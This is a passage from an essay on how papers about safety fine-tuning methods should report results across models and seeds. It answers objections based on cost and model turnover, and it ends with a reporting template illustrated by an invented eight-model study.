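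The most common objection to repeating training runs is cost, but fine-tuning runs often cost less than this objection suggests. Manoranjan and colleagues needed about 20 GPU-hours to train and test their largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. Even if every model took as long as the largest, two more seeds for all seven would take at most 285 GPU-hours, or about three days on four GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $860. Cost is a much stronger objection for methods like DACE, which train two models against each other with reinforcement learning, and stronger still for new pretraining runs. Requiring repeats for every method would shut out smaller teams, but those teams could still meet a rule that required authors to state what they repeated and report what they found. Lack of space isn't a good excuse for omitting this information, because NeurIPS doesn't count appendices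 towards its nine-page limit.

Another objection is that developers replace models so quickly that a detailed table is soon out of date. The three models in the DACE paper came out in 2024, about two years before the paper. But the average over those models is out of date too, and it may still be useful to know how much the effect varied and whether anything predicted the failures. The objection does count against the prediction interval, which assumes that the next model comes from the same population as the tested ones, because a newer model may not.

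The best way to keep a paper's results current is to let other teams add new models to its table. This is currently hard, even for methods that do the same job. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compare the original experiments on SafeLoRA with those on SaLoRA, another method for preserving safety during fine-tuning. The two teams fine-tuned different layers with different learning rates and numbers of epochs, and measured harm with different prompts and judges, so a row from one paper can't simply be added to the other's table. If teams publish their prompts, judge and settings, others can test the next generation of models in the same way.

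The strongest objection is that a developer who ships a single checkpoint can test that checkpoint. This is right, and no published table should replace the test. But no test catches everything, and the published failure rate affects how far to trust a pass. Suppose a developer's test catches 80% of failures and never fails a good model. If the technique fails on 25% of models, the chance that a model which passed is nevertheless a failure is

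(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75) ≈ 6%

If the technique fails on only 2% of models, the chance is 0.4%. The developer also has to choose a technique before it has a checkpoint to test, and would rather start with the one that rarely fails.

Authors may also leave out failures because reviewers might treat them as flaws in the method, though authors are unlikely to say so in a checklist. NeurIPS now has a category for papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result, and warns that the bar will be high. But the category doesn't help with a method that works on six models out of eight, because that isn't a negative result. To remove this incentive, reviewers would have to prefer a paper that reports two failures among eight models to one that reports three successes among three.

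### A reporting template

The eight gains used above come from an invented study. A team fine-tunes eight chat models from four families (A to D) to refuse harmful requests, using three seeds per model. The first table gives the percentage of harmful answers for every run.

| Model | Without fine-tuning | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 18 |
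| A2 | 26 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| B1 | 34 | 17 | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| B2 | 24 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| C1 | 28 | 14 | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| C2 | 22 | 15 | 32 | 34 | −5 |
| D1 | 25 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 13 |
| D2 | 20 | 26 | 25 | 30 | −7 |

The second table covers what a reader needs in order to interpret the first.

| Item | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Intervention | LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of refusals, with one group of settings for all models, chosen beforehand on two other models |
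| What the seed varied | The initial LoRA weights and the order of the examples |
| What stayed fixed | The starting checkpoint of each model, the training examples and the test prompts |
| Runs | 24 planned, 24 finished, all 24 in the table |
| Measurement | The same 2,000 harmful prompts with and without fine-tuning, one answer each; standard error of one run's gain below 1.5 points |
| Check on the judge | Two people labelled 100 answers from each model, and agreed with the judge on 91% to 95% of them, depending on the model |
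| Definition of failure, set in advance | A rise in harmful answers of at least 3 points, averaged over the seeds |
| Failures | 2 of 8 models (25%, interval 3% to 65%); 5 of 24 runs |
| Average gain | 10 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 18) |
| Forecast for a new model | Prediction interval −15 to 35, but unreliable because the gains form two clusters |
| Possible explanation | C2 and D2 both have fewer than 4 billion parameters, but so does A2. Noticed afterwards and not tested on new models |
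| Population | Open chat models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, tested in English. No base models, larger models or models trained with reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning |

The separate columns for seeds show that the technique harmed D2 with all three seeds but C2 with only two, which the averages don't show. Another attempt on C2 might therefore succeed. A team that had run only the first seed would have counted C2 as a success and reported one failure in eight.

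The entry for possible explanations keeps readers from treating an apparent pattern, that small models fail, as a finding. The entry on population also limits what they can conclude. A developer with a 70-billion-parameter model can learn from this study that the technique sometimes backfires, but not how often it would at that size.
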